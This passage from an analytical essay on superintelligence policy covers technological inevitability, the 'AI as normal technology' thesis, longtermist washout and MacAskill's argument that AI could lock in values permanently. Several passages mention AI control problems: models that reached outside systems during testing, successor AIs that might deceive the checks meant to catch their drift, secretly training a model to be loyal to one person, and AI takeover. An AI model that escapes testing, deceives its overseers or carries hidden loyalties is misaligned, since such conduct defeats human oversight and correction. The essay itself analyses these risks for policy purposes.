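Choice and cost are harder to separate in nuclear power. American utilities cancelled many reactors because construction had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, but stricter safety rules were one of the reasons for the expense. Austria is a clearer case because it had already finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when voters rejected nuclear power in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%. The construction money had been spent, so economics favored switching the plant on, but Austria never did. France came to depend on reactors for roughly two thirds of its electricity, while Germany closed its last three in 2023. Countries with similar wealth and access to the same technology can evidently stay on different paths for decades.

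Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. This is a good answer, because nothing else would do the job of a superintelligence that worked as its builders hoped.

Human reproductive cloning has no close substitute either. Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997 and the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018, yet nobody has produced evidence of a cloned human baby. Many countries ban it. Grace is struck by how little countries pursue human cloning and genetic engineering, even without an explicit agreement, although both could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes there.

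Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, but think a single generation is too short a test. A country that had cloned its best physicist in 2000 would now have a 26-year-old who might not want to be a physicist. Choice explains most of the restraint on cloning, but abstaining meant giving up very little.

Much more was at stake in Grace's example of a vaccine against strep A bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The science is also difficult, since there was still no licensed vaccine in 2025, roughly two decades after the ban ended. Even so, people plainly do hold back valuable technologies. But none of these examples involved one country giving up a quick and decisive advantage over another.

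The US government tried and failed to restrain encryption in the 1990s. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, promoted a chip with a back door for the police, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that court rulings and executive action ended the controls, and that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

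Anyone can copy an AI model with published weights at almost no cost, as with encryption software, but training a new frontier model takes huge numbers of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless deny that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals match frontier capabilities within months. A shortage of chips can probably determine who reaches a given capability first, but it does much less to stop others from reaching it later, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required.

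### The same destination can have a different date and owner

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test of whether humanity can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. Humanity built and kept them, but they have spread less than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Most countries with the money and engineers to build them have gone without, despite the overwhelming military advantage they offer, in some cases because an ally promised protection. Inspections, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation were needed to keep the number that low.

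The bomb also shows that a technology can be nearly inevitable while it is still undecided who will get it first. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, somebody was probably going to build a bomb, but few people would deny that it mattered that the United States did so before Nazi Germany. The telephone is a similar case with lower stakes. The world would have had telephones without Bell, but he got the patent after the patent office recorded his filing as the fifth of the day and Elisha Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

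The date a technology arrives can change as well. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but Grace notes that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Barnett and colleagues also assume that dates can change, since they want to speed up automation so that people alive today benefit from the cures it could bring.

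A tech tree leaves the order of arrival partly open, even if nobody can change the tree. Telescopes have to come after lenses, but many inventions don't depend on each other. Suppose a threat requires five inventions in sequence and the defense against it requires five others. There are

$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

orders in which all ten could arrive without breaking either sequence, and the defense is complete before the threat in half of them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, relies on this kind of freedom when he argues that differential technology development is achievable.

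Machines could converge on the same abilities without being built the same way. Barnett and colleagues cite the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, and has a lens, an iris and a retina in both. But the nerve fibers of a human eye run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, causing a blind spot that octopuses don't have because their fibers run behind the retina. Similarly, two superintelligent systems could have the same abilities while people could read the reasoning of only one. That difference would survive competition if readable reasoning put developers at little disadvantage, but would tend to disappear if the disadvantage were large.

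The argument that someone will eventually build superintelligence, whatever people choose now, is therefore a serious objection to the hope that nobody ever will. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that present choices can affect when superintelligence arrives, whether its safeguards come first and who controls it.

### Is superintelligence the wrong thing to plan for?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism but have a different reason to doubt that governments should organize policy around superintelligence. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI resembles electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings and work around production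 lines. Generative AI is used less than its popularity suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

They also think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They focus on power over the world, which people have always gained by using tools, and they see AI as another tool. They expect there to be few real tasks on which AI alone far outperforms people using AI. Two of their predictions are specific enough to test: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

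They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. That means early warning systems, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how criminals actually use AI. In a later essay, they call for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their case against aggressive safety laws doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

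The American labor market has so far behaved much as they expected. Despite the rapid growth in time horizons, HRD America reported that unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled. Open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, which supports their view that restricting access gains little time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about danger have proved less accurate. In 2025 they wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant. In 2026 three leading companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. The pair had also expected automated searches for software flaws to favor defenders. In their later essay, they concede that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They still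 think defenders can adapt, as they did after the first internet worms, and that temporarily restricting access could give them time to do so.

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy also does little to slow automated AI research. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, but an AI company can use one on its own code almost as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. That matches events so far, but METR estimates that this gradual growth has already helped to double Anthropic's pace.

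In a follow-up guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers against adopting their view just because GPT-5 disappointed. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't make anyone abandon it, because the thesis is about how technology spreads through society. That is consistent, but it means their view offers little insight into a company that is its own main customer for new AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that impacts may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't make a technology continuous with earlier ones. It still suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, on the grounds that the United States should keep its defenses ahead of its adversaries' weapons.

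In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more political criticism. They argue that people who assume superintelligence is coming treat it as a fact that every policy must fit, rather than an outcome that policy could promote or prevent. They also distrust the arithmetic behind some warnings, in which a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm to people now. AlgorithmWatch would put human rights and democratic control first. It develops methods for assessing an AI system's effects on rights, and investigates discrimination by algorithms, the spread of data centers and the conditions of workers who train AI.

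When the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, it also delayed the rights assessments that the Act requires of some users. This set back AlgorithmWatch's priorities, but there is little sign that fear of superintelligence caused the delay.

Many people who worry about superintelligence can also fairly say that they aren't determinists. Bensinger and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence altogether, and the short forecasts don't rule out a deliberate slowdown. And if forecasts as short as Christiano's are right, the case for acting doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant generations.

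Both camps can support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyberdefenses. The camps disagree about open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage because such models spread power and help defenders. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. A government can later lift a restriction but can't undo a release. Even so, officials may be slow to give up the power, and a few companies may have become dominant in the meantime.

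## Could the effects outlast the arrival of superintelligence?

A choice made now could determine who controls the first superintelligence and still make no difference to anyone alive in a million years. Some philosophers argue that the effects of almost everything people do "wash out" over long enough periods, meaning that an action no longer makes any predictable difference to how good the world is. They often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. If they are right, early choices about AI matter in the very long run only if they prevent extinction.

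Long-run effects can change which present choices are better, although people who might live under a badly controlled superintelligence in 2035 already have reason enough to want better choices now. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, wrote with Guive Assadi, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for as long as civilization lasts. If a good future is worth 100 points, rejecting the government gives an expected 99 points and accepting it gives 95. Someone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects would leave out the lasting 5% loss and accept the government.

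### How could an effect last that long?

MacAskill's main reply to the objection is Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He sets three conditions for an effect to matter in the very long run: things could easily have gone differently, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and it changes how good people should expect the future to be.

The second condition is very hard to meet, because small risks add up. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, supposes that an action's intended effect has an even chance of surviving each century. Its chance of surviving a billion years is then less than one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even if the risk of the effect disappearing is only 1% every million years, it has a 0.004% chance of lasting that long.

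MacAskill answers that the risk need not stay constant. He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A great deal depends on whether the leaders also become surer of success each time. If they have a 10% risk of losing power in the first ten years, their chances of still holding it are:

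| Later risk of losing power | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 10% per period, with each period twice as long as the last | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Periods double and the risk per period halves | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row the leaders last a very long time but eventually fall. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the general condition. If $h(t)$ is the rate at which power is at risk at time $t$, the chance of still holding it is

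$$S(t)=e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}.$$

This stays above zero forever only if the integral is finite, which roughly means that the risk per year must fall faster than $1/t$.

MacAskill thinks advanced AI could reduce the risk this much by removing the usual causes of change, such as the death of a ruler. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Medicine might also eventually let human rulers live indefinitely.

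Children also grow up to disagree with their parents, but most future beings may be AI systems, and their designers can choose their values. A dictator could design a population that sincerely approves of the regime, and would then have little need for secret police. Even in a free society, people might use the same power to make their descendants share the moral mistakes of the time. People could also make their own views permanent. A religious zealot who could edit his own mind might choose to be certain of his faith forever, and to want to stay certain.

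Competition is another source of change, and a single world power would face much less of it. If several powers survive, the division between them could last, provided that territory is much easier to defend than to attack. Defenders on Earth have never kept such an advantage for long, since attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks defenders probably would have this advantage between stars, though he isn't confident. A defender could see an attack coming across many light-years, keep moving its resources, and surround its star with dust that would wreck fast-moving ships.

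A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight until natural selection determined the winners. They might, if attackers have the advantage. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if one power dominates or defenders have a lasting advantage. In the summary, he also estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years. If it leads to explosive technological and industrial growth, he expects many of the necessary technologies to follow quickly.

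MacAskill also argues that human extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. If none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Rounding both chances to 50% leaves a 25% chance that it stays empty. Someone with no view about which civilization would be better should therefore value preventing extinction only about a quarter as much as they otherwise would.

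An AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilization too, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is judging one civilization to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people could make that judgment but not compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. The second comparison does seem harder, since those two futures may have much more in common.

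### What would it mean to settle a third of the future?

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. One way for the variance to fall by a third is for the events of this century to move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%:

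$$\frac{0.79\times0.21}{0.5\times0.5}\approx\frac{2}{3}.$$

Most of the uncertainty would remain, but the amount resolved would be very large for a single century. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgment, not the output of a model. He had earlier argued that the present era was very unlikely to be especially influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticized that argument, partly for defining an influential time ambiguously.

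A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone can steer the outcome. In the example, people in 2026 might have no idea which decisions lead to the 79% and which to the 21%.

### Could an AI enforce a constitution forever?

MacAskill takes his most important mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Like economists, they call a feature of the world "locked in" once far fewer long-run outcomes for it remain likely, even if it keeps changing. Values are locked in when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. Values could last simply because the people or machines in power keep enforcing them, whereas buyers stay with a keyboard layout because switching is expensive.

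In MacAskill's summary of the argument, a dominant world power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would take four steps:

1. It aligns an AI so that the AI understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI the means, either by letting it govern or by building all military and police systems to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places.
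4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AIs in charge still have the same goal after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Storage is the easiest part. If the AI keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and replaces any that fail, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is $10^{-20}$, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. But a hostile army or a mistaken order could destroy every copy at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would make the loss practically certain over a billion years.

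The argument depends much more on alignment. Reloading the original AI can reveal that a later one has drifted, but if the original misunderstood the constitution slightly, its successors could pass every check and preserve the misunderstanding. The original would also have to judge successors that might be far more capable and able to deceive it. Developers already find it harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra than its predecessor, and nobody has aligned anything like a superintelligence.

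The argument also requires that no outsider disrupt the system. Without a dominant power, two countries could in principle have AI enforce a treaty between them, but each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. That would take much better methods for interpreting an AI's internal numbers.

Schwitzgebel doubts that such a rigid system would survive, because it might be unable to respond to a problem its founders never imagined. An AI with some freedom to interpret the constitution could adapt better, but it could also drift further from what the founders meant.

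In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Karnofsky, 2021), Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century could be the most important ever, and noted that no in-depth technical report supported his discussion of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made a much fuller argument the following year, though it is still about machines that do not exist.

### From a rule in 2027 to the values that last

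Rules set now on who may direct the most capable models could affect lasting values. *Better Futures* suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, limiting even senior executives' access to models, and buying military AI from several providers. If Congress passed such rules in 2027, four things would have to go right for them to improve the very long run.

**The rules must still work when superintelligence arrives.** Lawmakers can influence this condition most directly, but the record of early AI rules is mixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, companies may have barely begun to comply. If it arrives in 2050, the rules will have to stay in force through six presidential elections. A developer could also defeat them by secretly training a model to be loyal to one person.

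**Today's choices could change who holds the most capable AI when superintelligence arrives.** Regulation might stop an American executive or general from seizing control. It would do little if China built superintelligence first or stole the model, and it would make no difference if nobody was going to attempt a coup. This effect is very uncertain because it depends on rivals as well as on the people the rules cover.

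**Whoever is in control makes their values last.** Many rulers have tried to do this with cruder tools. The crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. It is therefore easy to believe that whoever is in control would try, but whether they could succeed depends on the unproven steps of the constitution argument. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but they don't give a figure for either.

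**Those values are better than the ones that would otherwise have lasted.** MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing view. These are good reasons to prefer shared control. But a democratic majority could also lock in a terrible mistake, for example about how to treat AI systems that can suffer. Nobody can check this link against experience.

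If each link has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is

$$0.5^4=6.25\%.$$

| Chance of each link | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.8% |

A 6% chance of improving the whole future would still be worth a great deal. But the last link differs from the others. If one of the first three fails, the rules leave the very long run as it was, whereas if the fourth fails, they may make it worse. With a 50% chance on the fourth link, and possible gains and losses of the same size, the expected benefit is zero. If the chance of a better outcome is 60%, the benefit is worth as much as a

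$$0.5^3\times(0.6-0.4)=2.5\%$$

chance of a certain improvement. Small differences in how well people can predict the value of an outcome therefore matter enormously.

### Can anyone tell which lasting effects are good?

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that MacAskill argues well that some effects could have gone otherwise and will last, but finds no evidence for his third condition, that their value is predictable. For instance, immortality would certainly shape the future, but immortal people might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than anyone alive today.

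Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that people are clueless about what will be good in a billion years. To show that flimsy numbers can make a persuasive case for almost any conclusion about the distant future, he invents one for nuclear war, which he does not want. In his example, the war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% a century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%.

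One reply is that people don't need to forecast the distant future in detail. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains that many proposals aim to steer the world toward or away from "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist once the world enters them. Some of these could begin soon, so people would only need to forecast events up to that point. But they would still need to know whether a lasting state is a good one. They can probably judge that a sadistic dictatorship would be bad, but they have much less basis for choosing between two ways of dividing the galaxy.

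Schwitzgebel's objection is also weaker over shorter periods. He thinks people can make humble guesses about the next thousand years, and he supports taking AI risk seriously on that basis. A rule that prevented a dictatorship lasting several centuries would be a great achievement even if its effects later disappeared.

A superintelligence might also undo whatever people arrange beforehand. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of a space treaty, which could be a mistake now if superintelligence would later help people write a better one. The early treaty's effects may not last if later generations can replace it, but it may do lasting harm if they can't. The outcome depends partly on whom the superintelligence obeys. One built to enforce the treaty would defend it even if it could easily write a better one.

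The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, many early differences between them would disappear. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a ruler might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Groups with different values might also divide up the resources and keep their shares. These possibilities make convergence far from certain, but they don't show how much to expect.

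If later people will know more, today's lawmakers have a reason to leave decisions open for them. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against locking in current best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. *Better Futures* recommends sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

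The satellite network Intelsat began this way, under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But renewal dates also encourage powerful groups to spend heavily on influencing the next version. And an expiry date is useful only if nobody has become powerful enough by then to ignore it.
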